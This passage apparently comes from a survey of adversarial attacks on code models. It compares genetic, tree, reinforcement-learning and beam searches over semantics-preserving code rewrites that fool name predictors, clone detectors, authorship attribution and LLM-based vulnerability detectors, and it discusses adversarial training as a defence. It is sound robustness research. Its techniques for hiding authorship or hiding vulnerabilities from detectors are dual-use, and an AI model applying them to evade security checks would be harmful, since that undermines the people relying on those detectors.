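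The gap makes sense because these transformations interfere with each other. For example, constant folding replaces an expression such as `undefined` with a simpler equivalent. Turning it on raised the number of variables that JSNice got wrong from zero to two in one function, but lowered it from three to two in another function of the same project. Liu and colleagues therefore allowed different sequences for different groups of functions. Without separate sequences, the reduction was 23%. Some of the best sequences were shorter than Closure's, so adding another transformation did not always help.

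### Evolving lists of changes

Genetic algorithms keep a population of candidates, combine parts of the better ones and make random alterations. *Searching for Quality* (Applis, Panichella and Marang, 2023) uses one to test code2vec, which predicts the names of Java methods.

Each candidate in their search is a list of pairs. A pair gives a node in the syntax tree and the transformation to apply there. There are seven transformations to choose from:

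- wrapping code in `if (true)`
- putting it in the else-branch of an `if (false)`
- adding an unused variable
- renaming a variable
- renaming an argument
- passing an expression through a function that returns it unchanged
- adding a neutral element, such as `+ 0`

The population has ten lists, which start with one random change each. To choose a parent, the search draws four lists at random and takes the best, which is called tournament selection. Crossover then swaps entries between two parents at randomly chosen positions. For `longest_run`, two parents might be:

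```
parent 1:  (return, if-true)   (best, rename)   (run + 1, add zero)
parent 2:  (bit == 1, wrap)    (bit, rename)
```

If crossover swaps only the first position, the children are:

```
child 1:   (bit == 1, wrap)    (best, rename)   (run + 1, add zero)
child 2:   (return, if-true)   (bit, rename)
```

Each mutation step has a 50% chance of happening. A mutation adds random changes 80% of the time, up to 20 per list, and removes one change otherwise. Removal keeps lists from filling with changes that do nothing. The ten best of the parents and children form the next generation. A run ends after 360 minutes or after eight generations without improvement.

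Every pair refers to a node of the original tree, so crossover can combine any two lists. However, a pair cannot refer to code that another pair has inserted. For example, the search could add a block under `if (false)` but could not then rewrite the `false` condition.

The score is code2vec's F1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Applis and colleagues applied each list to a sample of 350 Java files and measured F1 across the whole sample. This gives the search gradual feedback even though it uses only the model's final answers. A change that flips three more of several hundred predicted names lowers the F1 slightly, whereas an attacker with a single program would see only whether its prediction flipped. The disadvantage is that the search finds one list that harms predictions on average, and a different list may do more harm for any particular method.

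Given equal time, genetic search lowered the model's F1 score from 0.50 to 0.40, and random search lowered it to 0.47. This difference was consistent over ten runs of each search. The relative falls in F1 were 20% and 6%; the paper reports them as 10% and 3%, which are percentage points.

The most common changes in the winning lists were the `if (true)` wrapper and the function that returns its input, while renaming was the least common. Both common changes add five or six nodes to the syntax tree. code2vec uses a random sample of paths through that tree, so extra nodes can displace informative paths from the sample.

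Applis and colleagues found that damage rose almost in proportion to the number of changes. To find short lists of changes that still did a lot of damage, they tried a score that rewarded damage and penalised length. It failed because the reward and penalty cancelled out, so every list scored about the same. The near-proportional rise also suggests that the effects of the changes mostly added up, with no strong interaction on average.

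Code2vec returns a ranked list of names, and its mean reciprocal rank is higher when the correct name is nearer the top. The genetic search lowered the F1 from 0.50 to 0.40 but improved the mean reciprocal rank from 0.56 to 0.68, which makes the fall in F1 harder to interpret. Searches that tried to change the reciprocal rank directly, or to raise the F1, achieved nothing.

### Growing a tree of sequences

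Quiring and colleagues use a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method made well known by the Go program AlphaGo, to hide who wrote a program. They treat the attack as a game in which each transformation is a move.

The root of the tree is the current program, and each branch is a transformation. With up to 36 transformations available at each node, there are about 60 million sequences of length five. The search therefore uses four steps to choose which parts of the tree to explore.

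1. Selection: starting at the root, it moves from child to child until it reaches a node that it has not yet evaluated.
2. Simulation: from that node, it generates a batch of random sequences of up to five transformations and runs the model on the program at the end of each.
3. Expansion: it adds these sequences to the tree. Sequences that begin with the same transformation share a node.
4. Backpropagation: it records each score at every node on the way back to the root and adds one to that node's visit count.

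The selection rule alternates between three criteria: the highest average score, the fewest visits and the largest spread of scores. In the invented example below, a higher score means the model is closer to the wrong answer, and each criterion selects a different child.

| First move | Scores so far | Average | Visits | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `for` to `while` | 0.40, 0.44 | 0.42 | 2 | 0.02 |
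| Swap branches | 0.10, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.22 |
| Insert a print | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | 0 |

Choosing by average selects the loop rewrite, choosing by visit count selects the print, and choosing by spread selects the branch swap. A large spread means that a move's effect depends heavily on the moves that follow it, so choosing by spread directs the search towards possible interactions between moves.

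After a set number of rounds, the search applies whichever first move has the highest average score, and the resulting program becomes the new root. In the example, it would choose the loop rewrite, although the best single sequence begins by swapping the branches. The attack ends when it succeeds, reaches its move limit, or stops improving.

This attack can keep its simulations short because it gets a score from the model after any sequence of transformations, whereas a Go program normally has to play a game to the end to find out whether a move was good. The attack can also score a batch of sequences in parallel.

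Quiring and colleagues tested the attack on C++ programs by 204 people who had solved the same eight problems in a programming contest. Two attribution methods identified the correct author about 90% and 88% of the time. The attack made them misattribute 99% of the programs they had attributed correctly, usually by changing fewer than five lines in files that averaged 74 lines. Making a program look like the work of a particular person was harder, succeeding in 77% and 81% of cases when the attacker had two other files by that person, and in 71% and 69% without them.

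One of these imitations needed four transformations, each matching a habit of the target author. The attack introduced a new name for a data type, turned a `for` loop into a `while` loop, moved a variable declaration out of the loop, and replaced the C++ output commands with C's `printf`.

Quiring and colleagues chose tree search because a single transformation often leaves the score unchanged, which would stop a search that looks only one step ahead. This is a good argument, but they did not test it by running a simpler search. For one of the attribution methods, a few small edits such as extra `include` lines were often enough to hide the author, and random search might well have found many of those edits. The argument is more convincing for imitating another author, which usually took more changes.

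### Training an agent to choose

The searches so far start again for every new program. Reinforcement learning can instead train a neural network, called an agent, on many programs so that it learns which transformation to try next. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Challenging Machine Learning-based Clone Detectors via Semantic-preserving Code Transformations*, apply it to clone detectors. (Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Effective Software Obfuscation Sequences with Reinforcement Learning*, use it to choose sequences for obfuscation.)

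The agent receives the current program as a list of numbers and picks one of 15 transformations, such as renaming, rewriting a loop, splitting a constant or adding junk code. A simple clone detector called TextLSTM then compares the result with the original program. If TextLSTM no longer classifies the two as clones, the agent receives a reward of 10 and the attempt ends. Otherwise it receives a penalty of 0.5 times the textual similarity between the new and previous versions. Adding junk code brings an extra penalty that grows each time, to keep the agent from adding it indefinitely.

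Suppose every unsuccessful step leaves a similarity of 0.9 and so incurs a penalty of 0.45. An attempt that succeeds after two such steps receives a total reward of 9.1, and one that succeeds after ten receives 5.5, so training favours short sequences. The small penalties also give the agent something to learn from before its first success, since TextLSTM outputs only a yes or a no.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues compared the agent with random, genetic and sampling searches on 52,000 programs. The table shows each method's running time and three detectors' F1 scores on the resulting programs. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

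| Search | Hours | TextLSTM | ASTNN | TBCCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.990 |
| Random | 0.88 | 0.882 | 0.701 | 0.891 |
| Genetic | 4.33 | 0.666 | 0.592 | 0.739 |
| Sampling | 20.70 | 0.877 | 0.676 | 0.908 |
| Trained agent | 168 | 0.502 | 0.530 | 0.863 |

The agent was the most effective against TextLSTM and ASTNN, but the comparison is not a fair test of the search methods because only the agent received feedback from a detector. That detector was TextLSTM, where the agent's lead over random search was largest. The genetic search looked for the version whose text differed most from the original, and the sampling search looked for the most unusual code. Even so, the genetic search beat the agent on TBCCD and came close on ASTNN in about a fortieth of the time.

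Random search produced only one version of each program. In 168 hours, it could have produced about 190 versions of each, and a tester could have run TextLSTM on all of them and kept any that the model missed. The table doesn't include that comparison, so we can't tell from it whether the training was worth the time.

### What each search reuses

MHM carries only the current program from one step to the next. It keeps no record of rejected names, so it can try the same bad name again. Each step also has to wait for the result of the previous one. The advantage is that a step takes just one query.

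A genetic search reuses parts of successful candidates. This works well when a change does damage regardless of which other changes accompany it. If two changes are harmful only together, a child that inherits just one of them has no advantage from it, although the parent with both can survive into the next generation. Each run by Applis and colleagues took about four hours, mostly because every generation required running code2vec on the whole sample for each new list of changes.

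Tree search reuses information about how sequences begin. This helps when one transformation creates places to apply later ones, such as a loop rewrite that introduces a new variable. When order doesn't matter, tree search is wasteful because it doesn't apply results from one order to other orders that lead to the same program.

Of these methods, only the trained agent reuses what it learned from other programs. That would help an attacker with a single program very little, but a tester with tens of thousands could spread the effort of training across all of them.

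### Do costlier searches win on the same budget?

The studies above use different models, transformations and scores, so their success rates do not show which search is best. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) make a more controlled comparison in *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*. They give seven searches the same candidate names and run them on the same three models and four tasks: author identification, clone detection, program classification and vulnerability detection.

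The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the tasks, and the number of queries relative to greedy search. PWVS, CodeAttack and RNNS are variants of greedy search that rank or filter the renamings differently.

| Search | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 | Average | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 40.4 | 40.4 | 54.6 | 45.1 | 1 |
| RNNS | 40.2 | 42.0 | 55.0 | 45.8 | 1.1 |
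| PWVS | 40.4 | 41.8 | 56.1 | 46.1 | 1.3 |
| Beam, width 2 | 40.9 | 42.0 | 55.4 | 46.1 | 1.8 |
| CodeAttack | 41.9 | 41.3 | 54.8 | 46.0 | 5.4 |
| Genetic | 40.3 | 52.9 | 54.6 | 49.3 | 6.2 |
| MHM | 30.1 | 34.8 | 49.1 | 38.0 | 7.1 |
| Random | 16.0 | 20.7 | 41.8 | 26.2 | 0.03 |

Wen and colleagues report that greedy search took about 25,000 queries on average, more than ten times what Du and colleagues measured for similar attacks. The ratios are therefore more reliable than the absolute numbers.

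Genetic search has the highest average, but its lead comes almost entirely from GraphCodeBERT. On the other two models, it did no better than greedy search and used several times as many queries. Part of the lead on GraphCodeBERT also comes from a small sample. In the authorship attribution task, the model had classified only 99 programs correctly, and genetic search fooled it on 65 of these, compared with 48 for greedy search.

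MHM used the most queries and had the lowest success rate apart from random search. This may be partly because its acceptance rule only weakly favors more damaging programs.

The comparison behind random search's low figure is unfair, because random search used about a thirtieth of greedy search's queries and chose random strings of characters as names, while the other searches used plausible names. When greedy search also used random strings, it succeeded in 45.7% of cases, compared with 26.2% for random search, but it still made over seven times as many queries. With the same strings, genetic search succeeded in 53.2% of cases and made 21 times as many queries as greedy search.

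None of these comparisons gives the searches equal query budgets. That is hard to arrange because greedy search stops once it has dealt with every variable, but it can use more queries if it has more names to try. Wen and colleagues' second set of names roughly does this by offering up to 90 names for each variable instead of 30, ranked by how little they change the model's representation of the whole program. With this set, greedy search succeeded in 51.0% of cases. Genetic search with the original names succeeded in 49.3% and used about four and a half times as many queries.

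So better candidate names helped greedy search more than switching to a search method that uses more queries would have. However, three developers flagged 21% to 35% of the resulting programs as unnatural, compared with 6% to 10% for the original names. The better names also weakened the attack on clone detection. When genetic search used the larger set too, it reached 53.5%, 2.5 points more than greedy search, but needed over four times as many queries.

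The order in which a search visits the variables mattered even less. In Wen and colleagues' tests with beam search, ranking the variables again after every change by trying replacement names gave a success rate of 47.4%, compared with 46.6% for ranking them once, but took three and a half times as many queries. A random order gave 45.9%. If renaming one variable often changed which of the others were most vulnerable, ranking them again should have helped more. This fits with the small gains from combining renamings in some of the earlier experiments, but the benchmark includes no structural changes, so how those behave remains unknown.

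A better use of a large budget may be to run two different searches. On vulnerability detection, greedy and genetic search each missed about a fifth of the failures that the other found. Running genetic search and RNNS separately gave an average success rate of 56.2% with the original names, counting a success by either one. ALERT also combines two searches, but it passes the program left by a failed greedy search to a genetic search. It succeeded in 47.8% of cases, slightly less than genetic search alone. Starting the second search afresh seems to work better than continuing from where greedy search got stuck.

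The bug tests in *XOXO* suggest something similar for larger models, where combining renamings usually added only a few percentage points to what an unguided search for single renamings had achieved.

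## Does a more varied set of transformations make combinations stronger?

Most of the searches so far chose from a short list of hand-written transformations. No search can find a damaging program that its transformations can't produce, so adding transformations may help more than improving the search. *Auto-SPT* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write new transformations, both to attack clone detectors (models that judge whether two programs do the same thing) and to make training data for them.

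### How Auto-SPT makes its transformations

In the first step, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro receives five Python programs and describes one semantics-preserving transformation (SPT) that would work on all of them. Language models tend to repeat a few ideas, so each prompt also lists the transformations proposed so far and includes an instruction to propose a different one.

This produced 20 transformations, including "Nested Function Encapsulation with Dynamic Execution" and "Dimensional Array Flattening with Dynamic Offset Mapping". In `longest_run`, the nested-function rewrite might move the body into an inner function, call it and return the result.

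In the second step, the model turns each description into a small program that reads Python code and prints a rewritten version. It writes 20 such implementations of each transformation, and Auto-SPT keeps the one with the highest reward:

`R(T) = (1/n) · sum over i of A(xᵢ, T(xᵢ)) · L(xᵢ, T(xᵢ))`

T is the implementation, and x₁ to xₙ are 1,000 validation programs with unit tests. A is 1 if the rewritten program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. L, the attacker's loss, is the clone detector's distance between the original and rewritten programs, defined as 1 minus its score for the pair being clones. It runs from 0 to 1.

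A rewrite adds nothing to the reward if it breaks the program or leaves it unchanged. But the reward is an average, so an implementation that often fails can still score higher than a more reliable one if its successful rewrites have larger distances. Suppose one implementation works on 900 of the 1,000 programs with a distance of 0.4, and another works on 600 with a distance of 0.7. Their rewards are 0.36 and 0.42, so Auto-SPT keeps the second, even though it fails more often.

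This may be why the generated renaming was less reliable than a handwritten one. It changed the program and passed the tests on 760 of 1,000 programs, compared with 989 for the version in ReCode, an earlier robustness test. For four familiar kinds of transformation, the counts were:

| Transformation | Handwritten | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Rename variables | 989 | 760 |
| Rewrite conditions | 680 | 458 |
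| Convert `for` and `while` loops | 621 | 706 |
| Swap if-else branches | 241 | 218 |

Hooda and colleagues describe the two columns as roughly equal, but the generated versions worked in about 15% fewer cases overall.

The 20 new transformations vary much more in how many programs they work on. One worked on 840 and another on only 11. Summing the counts for all 20 gives an average of 6.6 working transformations per program. The paper states that every program has at least nine applicable transformations, which can be true only if that number includes transformations that break the program.

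### Searching 920 candidates out of ten trillion

The third step combines the transformations with a beam search of width five. In each round, it discards results that are invalid or fail the unit tests, then keeps the five that the detector rates least similar to the original.

With 20 transformations and ten rounds, the search tests 920 candidates. The first round tests 20, because the beam holds only the original program, and each of the other nine tests 5 × 20 = 100. There are 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, sequences of ten transformations. Testing one candidate takes about 0.04 seconds with the detector GraphCodeBERT, so the search takes about 37 seconds per program, while trying every sequence would take about 13,000 years.

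Writing the transformations took about 400 requests to the language model and cost less than $50. The transformations then run as ordinary programs, so the search makes no requests to a language model.

### Separating variety from number

Hooda and colleagues tested four detectors on Python solutions to programming contest problems. Two solutions counted as clones if they solved the same problem. They trained all of CodeBERT for this task, but only the last layer of the other three models.

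They ran the search with four sets of transformations. The first contained ReCode's handwritten versions of the four familiar kinds, and the second contained one generated version of each. The third contained five generated versions of each, 20 in total, and the fourth contained the 20 new kinds. The table gives the average distance between the original program and the worst version the search found.

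| Detector | 4 handwritten | 4 generated | 20 versions of the same 4 kinds | 20 new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.243 | 0.514 | 0.533 | 0.947 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.092 | 0.115 | 0.147 | 0.721 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.285 | 0.292 | 0.390 | 0.803 |
| Arctic Embed M | 0.067 | 0.097 | 0.194 | 0.929 |

These are distances, not success rates, but for CodeBERT the two are probably close. The paper gives an average distance of 0.947 ± 0.218. If 0.218 is a standard deviation, it is almost the largest possible for values between 0 and 1 with that average, so most programs must have ended up near a distance of 1 and a few near 0.

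A search with 20 transformations tests up to 920 candidates, while one with four tests at most 180, so a longer list might do better only because the search gets more attempts. The third set, of 20 old-style implementations, controls for this by allowing as many attempts as the set of 20 new kinds. If its other implementations are about as reliable as the ones in the earlier table, it also has more working options per program, about 10.7 compared with 6.6.

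Most of the increase in distance came from new kinds of transformation rather than from more attempts. For CodeBERT, going from 4 to 20 implementations of the old kinds raised the distance by only 0.019, and replacing them with 20 new kinds raised it by another 0.414. For the other three detectors, extra implementations added between 0.03 and 0.10, and new kinds added between 0.41 and 0.74.

Better implementations of the same four kinds of transformation raised the distance from 0.243 to 0.514 for CodeBERT but barely changed it for the other detectors.

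### Variety or individual strength?

The control does not show that variety made the difference, because the new transformations may be stronger individually. Moving a function's logic into generators or delayed calls changes far more of the code than renaming a variable. If one of the 20 could reach a distance of 0.9 when applied alone, the other 19 would hardly matter. Hooda and colleagues do not report the distance each new transformation reaches on its own.

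Two further tests would help settle this. One would apply each new transformation alone, and repeatedly, with the same budget of 920 candidates. The other would compare 20 implementations of the strongest new kind of transformation with the set of 20 different kinds. If the mixed set still did much better, variety would be the likely reason.

The handwritten baseline, ReCode's four kinds of transformation, is also narrower than the best earlier sets. Zhang and colleagues used 15 transformations against clone detectors in 2021, and the eight that Ramakrishnan and colleagues used included print statements and dead code, which ReCode's four kinds do not. Still, four simple kinds are reasonably representative of common practice. Asgari and colleagues warn that a few simple types dominate robustness tests and may hide deeper weaknesses.

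Another missing number is the distance the detectors assign to two solutions written by different people for the same problem. If a detector often fails to recognise such pairs as clones, its failure on heavily rewritten code is less surprising.

### A measure of diversity

Hooda and colleagues also try to measure variety directly. They first define the diameter of a set of transformations, which is the largest distance between any two programs that the set can produce from x in k steps:

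`D(T) = max L(p, q)   over all programs p and q that k steps from T can produce`

T now stands for a set of transformations. The diversity of T is its diameter divided by the average diameter after removing one transformation:

`Δ(T) = D(T) / average over t in T of D(T without t)`

With three transformations, A, B and C, and a single step, each transformation produces one program. If the programs from A and B are 0.2 apart, those from A and C are 0.8 apart, and those from B and C are 0.7 apart, the diameter of the full set is 0.8. Removing A reduces the diameter to 0.7, removing B leaves it at 0.8, and removing C reduces it to 0.2, for an average of about 0.57. The diversity is the full diameter divided by this average, or about 1.41.

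Adding a fourth transformation that does almost exactly what C does leaves the diameter at 0.8, but removing C no longer matters because its near-copy remains. The average after a removal rises to 0.775 and the diversity falls to 1.03. The measure works as intended here, since the set became longer without becoming more varied.

Diversity can take its lowest possible value, 1, even when no two transformations are alike. Suppose 20 transformations produce 20 programs that are all 0.9 apart. Removing any one of them leaves the diameter at 0.9, so the diversity is 1. The measure captures how much the diameter shrinks when a typical member of the set is removed.

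For CodeBERT, Hooda and colleagues estimated diversity with a five-round beam search. It fell quickly as they added more implementations of the four old kinds, and going from 12 to 16 had almost no effect on strength. The new kinds stayed diverse up to 20. This is some evidence that the added strength doesn't all come from one new transformation. If it did, removing any of the other 19 would leave the diameter unchanged and pull the diversity towards 1.

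### The lemma linking diversity to strength

*Auto-SPT* also contains a lemma, printed without a proof, that is supposed to limit how strong a combination can be:

`largest distance from x after k steps ≤ Δ(T₁) · Δ(T₂) · … · Δ(Tₖ)`

The set T₁ contains one transformation. Each later set adds whichever remaining transformation increases the diameter most.

The first factor divides by the diameter of T₁ with its only transformation removed, which is undefined because an empty set produces no programs to compare. The second factor has a similar problem. With only one transformation, every sequence of k steps is the same, so the diameter is the distance between a program and itself. For a detector that recognises identical programs, this distance is 0, so Δ(T₂) divides by 0.

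Even if every factor had a value, the bound would be trivial. Removing a transformation can never increase the diameter, because the larger set can produce every program the smaller set can. Every diversity is therefore at least 1, and so is their product. Ten factors of 1.03, for example, give a limit of 1.34. Distance is at most 1 by definition, so the lemma would add no constraint.

Because the sets grow greedily, the lemma can still fail even if we always allow a step that does nothing and replace the first factor with the diameter of T₁. With these changes, the diameters would include distances from the original program, and the product could be less than 1.

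The earlier example of a pair that greedy search misses shows how. We can treat the drops in confidence in that example as distances from the original program. We also assume that no two rewritten programs are further apart than the largest of these distances, and that repeating a change has no effect.

For k = 2, the greedy rule starts with change A, whose diameter is 0.10, and then adds C, which raises the diameter to 0.15. Removing A leaves a diameter of 0.05 and removing C leaves 0.10. The average is 0.075, so the diversity is 0.15 / 0.075 = 2. The repaired lemma then gives a limit of 0.10 × 2 = 0.20, but B and C together have a diameter of 0.50.

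If doing nothing is an allowed step, the original program is among those that the set can produce, so no combination can move further from it than the set's diameter. Adding near-copies of existing transformations barely raises this limit, which is consistent with the small gains from 20 versions of the old kinds. A high limit doesn't guarantee that the set contains a damaging combination, though, so the case that variety makes attacks stronger rests on the experiments.

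### Other languages and other detectors

In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested 14 clone detectors on Java and C. They compared a composition of 11 transformations with one of 51, applying each in a fixed order without using the detector's output. Their results therefore describe one combined rewrite of each program, not the rewrite that is worst for the detector.

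The longer list of transformations was sometimes much stronger. On Java contest programs, the language model GPT-OSS-20B lost an average of 2.24 F1 points with the list of 11 and 27.18 with the list of 51. But the longer list can also make more edits to the same program, and this comparison doesn't control for the number of edits as Auto-SPT does.

Other results from the same programs suggest that a few strong transformations can cause most of the drop in a model's performance. All 51 together lowered CodeBERT's F1 score by 74.17 points, from 94.06 to 19.89. The 12 that insert or delete code that has no effect lowered it by 74.27 points when used alone.

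Repeating a single transformation was also effective. When Xu and colleagues applied one transformation, which inserts useless computations, four times, the median loss among ten specialised detectors was 70.34 points. The median for all 51 transformations, calculated from the published scores, is about 80. A different insertion, which adds branches that never run, made the same number of edits and lengthened the code by the same amount, but its median loss was 48.39 points. The content of the inserted code mattered as well as the amount.

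Different versions of one kind of transformation can expose different errors. Converting `for` loops to `while` loops lowered CodeBERT's score by about one point, as did converting the same loops to `do-while` loops, but only 38% of the newly misclassified pairs were common to both versions. An attacker could therefore benefit from choosing the better version for each program. However, both versions caused exactly the same errors in another detector, ASTNN.

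The transformations often had less effect on code from software projects than on contest programs. With all 51 transformations, CodeBERT lost 15.54 points on Java methods from software projects, and GraphCodeBERT lost 11.04, compared with 83.06 on the contest programs. But Toma, which compares simple token features, fell from 94.16 to 0.11 on the project code. Auto-SPT's distances of 0.7 to 0.95 may therefore be a poor guide to how badly the same models would fail on other kinds of code.

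The length of the rewritten code may also explain some failures. CodeBERT processes only a limited number of tokens and ignores the rest. On the contest programs, 15.8% of correctly recognised clones became errors when a rewrite pushed the code over that limit, compared with 8.8% in similar cases that stayed within it. Ten rounds of Auto-SPT's rewrites could also make programs much longer, so part of the distance may come from code that the detector never processes.

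Xu and colleagues also asked general language models directly whether two programs perform a similar task, which Hooda and colleagues did not try. On the Java contest programs, the performance of all four models fell less than that of any specialised detector. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 98.48 to 57.55, while Jev, a model that returns a score for each decision, fell only from 99.75 to 91.44.

### Generated transformations outside clone detection

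Adding a transformation can even help a model detect security flaws. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that some transformations improved detection by removing misleading surface cues. A search that uses the model's score can discard such a transformation, but a fixed composition always includes it.

Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection*, discovered transformation rules automatically. The coding agent Codex detected 52% fewer known flaws when they applied the full set of rules and 40% fewer when they applied a random half. This comparison changes both the number of rules and their variety, so it can't separate their effects.

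Language models can also take transformations from documentation. In *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model derive and implement behaviour-preserving rewrites from the official reference for the Rust programming language. The rewritten programs revealed 46 faults in six tools that check code for security problems, and the tools' developers have confirmed 17 of them. These tools use programmed rules rather than learned models, so the result does not show that the method would find as many useful test cases for a code model. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* instead collected 48 kinds of change from the history of real projects.

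*Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could write reusable rules for general code changes, such as repairs and migrations to new libraries. Strong models such as GPT-5.4 often could, but success depended heavily on the task and on how well the rule language suited the change.

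## Does training on single changes protect a model against combinations?

Rewritten programs can also be used as training data to teach a model to resist the changes that fool it. In its full min-max form, adversarial training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss on the most damaging combination of changes to each training program. Nobody can find that combination exactly for every program, so trainers use a substitute that takes less computation, usually applying one change at a time. A model trained this way may or may not withstand several changes at once.

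### Why the full search is too slow for training

Because the worst composition can change whenever the weights do, the full search would have to start again after every small batch of programs.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained each model on 150,000 functions. With eight transformations and k = 5, their Algorithm 1 would have to fill about 4.9 billion program sketches for a single pass through the data. At the speed they report for code2seq, this would take about 5.6 years. With k = 1, there are 1.2 million sketches, which would take about 12 hours.

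The format of the programs also makes a full search slower. Transformations work on the syntax tree, but seq2seq takes a sequence of words as input and code2seq takes a sample of paths through the tree. The search would have to call an external program-analysis tool and convert the result at every training step.

The researchers therefore train only against single transformations and generate all the sketches beforehand, so only the words in the blanks change during training. They choose new words once per pass through the data for seq2seq and once every two passes for code2seq. For each batch, they use the transformation with the highest total loss instead of the worst one for each function.

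This last shortcut weakens the training attack further. Suppose a batch has two functions. Inserting a print gives them losses of 2.0 and 0.5, and wrapping them in try/catch gives 0.4 and 1.8. The print is worse for the first function and the try/catch is worse for the second, but the print has the higher total (2.5 against 2.2), so both functions get the print and the second trains on a loss of 0.5 instead of 1.8.

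Adversarial training tends to make models worse on unaltered inputs. To limit this, the researchers weight the loss on the original programs by 0.4 and the loss on the altered ones by 0.6.

### From one change to five

The experiments compared this method with ordinary training and with two defences that need less computation. Data augmentation adds one randomly transformed copy of each function. Random adversarial training looks for the worst transformation but fills the blanks with random words. The table gives F1 scores on the Java dataset CodeSearchNet. Both attacks use gradients to choose the words.

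| Model | Training | No attack | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq | Ordinary | 32.3 | 17.2 | 9.8 |
| seq2seq | Augmentation | 32.6 | 21.4 | 15.6 |
| seq2seq | Adversarial, random words | 38.1 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| seq2seq | Adversarial, gradient words | 37.8 | 32.8 | 29.7 |
| code2seq | Ordinary | 39.2 | 19.6 | 12.1 |
| code2seq | Augmentation | 39.4 | 19.7 | 11.8 |
| code2seq | Adversarial, random words | 40.0 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
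| code2seq | Adversarial, gradient words | 40.6 | 27.5 | 22.0 |

Under the five-step attack, the ordinary seq2seq model kept 30% of its score. The adversarially trained model kept 79%, although its training had never included more than one change at a time. The four extra steps lowered the ordinary model's score by 7.4 points and the adversarially trained model's by 3.1. This drop was smaller with adversarial training in all eight pairings of model and dataset, which is good evidence that protection against single changes carries over to combinations of the same changes.

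Some of the gain from adversarial training is unrelated to attacks. It raised seq2seq's score on unaltered Java programs by 5.5 points, and on unaltered programs in the other three datasets by 2.9 to 7.5 points. Augmentation also supplies extra programs but hardly raised the score, so extra training data alone may not explain this gain.

Augmentation was an unreliable defence. Against the five-step attack, it improved seq2seq by 12 points on one dataset but only 2.6 on another, and it made almost no difference to code2seq on any dataset. Random adversarial training did much better on the Java dataset above, improving seq2seq by 15.3 points, compared with 19.9 for the gradient version. So a trainer who lacks the compute for gradients could still get much of the benefit by searching over transformations.

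The five-step attack tried only ten sampled sequences, so the true worst-case scores may be lower for both the ordinary model and the trained one.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues did not train a model on five-step sequences, so we can't tell how much more protection that would give than the k = 1 shortcut. Their attacks also used the same eight transformations as the training, so they tested the model on new combinations but not on new transformations.

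### Why code2seq gained less

Adversarial training raised seq2seq's score against five-step attacks by 14.8 to 19.9 points, depending on the dataset, and code2seq's by 5.0 to 11.9. Code2seq samples paths between leaves of the syntax tree, and a single transformation can alter many paths at once. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect that this is why code2seq improved less.

If a function's syntax tree has 20 leaves and five of them are the same variable, renaming that variable changes at least one end of 85 of the 190 paths between pairs of leaves, or 45%. For a model that reads the leaves as a sequence, the same renaming changes only 25% of the input.

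This is a reasonable guess, but the researchers did not test it. code2seq also trained on each set of words for two passes instead of one, which may have let it adapt to those particular words.

### Training against a stronger attack

Srikant and colleagues trained seq2seq on Python programs once with their own attack, using chosen sites and smoothing, and once with the earlier attack by Ramakrishnan and colleagues. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of three attacks on the resulting models.

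| Training | Earlier attack | Chosen sites | Chosen sites and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.87 | 23.16 | 30.25 |
| Against the earlier attack | 17.99 | 18.87 | 19.11 |
| Against the stronger attack | 12.73 | 13.01 | 13.75 |

Training against the stronger attack gave the best protection in every column, including against the weaker attack. This suggests that a poor search during training misses damaging changes, so the model never learns to resist them. However, both the training and the attacks changed only one site, so the experiment did not test protection against combinations.

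Training against the earlier attack (the middle row) helped surprisingly little, reducing that attack's success rate by less than two points. In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiment on the same collection of Python programs, a one-step attack lowered the ordinary model's score by 36% but the trained model's by only 11%. The two measures differ, since Srikant and colleagues attacked only functions that the model had named perfectly, but that may not fully explain the gap.

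### Kinds of change that were not in the training data

Hooda and colleagues tested the clone detector CodeBERT when the final attack included unfamiliar kinds of change. They trained it on pairs of programs, applying one random transformation to each training example with a probability of 0.5. The transformations came from the four familiar kinds, such as renaming and converting loops. They trained one version of the detector on the handwritten implementations of these transformations and another on the stronger implementations that Auto-SPT generated.

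The final attack was the usual beam search over compositions. Training on the handwritten versions helped mainly against those versions and only a little against the generated ones. Training on the generated versions helped against both, but only slightly against the 20 new kinds of transformation.

Here too, therefore, training on single changes protected against combinations, as long as the kinds of change stayed the same. Hooda and colleagues did not train a detector on the 20 new kinds, so their results don't show whether those kinds are harder to learn to resist or were just missing from the training data.

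*Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (He, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether training on single changes protects a model against combinations of those same kinds of change. The study used four small models, including CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, that turn a program into a list of numbers. Programs that do the same thing should get similar lists. The researchers gave the models extra training on Java and Python functions, each rewritten with one of six operators, such as renaming all variables or reversing an if-else.

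Part of the training loss compares the similarity s between two versions of a function with the similarities s′ between the first version and every other program in the batch:

`loss = −log [ exp(s / 0.1) / sum of exp(s′ / 0.1) ]`

The sum includes the matching version. Suppose a batch also contains two unrelated programs, with similarities of 0.5 and 0.4. The loss is about 0.02 if the matching version has a similarity of 0.9, but 0.86 if its similarity is only 0.5. Training therefore pushes the model to bring the two versions closer together.

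A common form of this loss allows each program only one match. If a batch contained two different rewrites of the same function, the loss would push one of them away as though it were unrelated. He and colleagues instead treat all versions of a function as matches and average the loss over them. They tested the method with one part removed at a time and found that matching multiple rewritten programs was the main source of the improvement.

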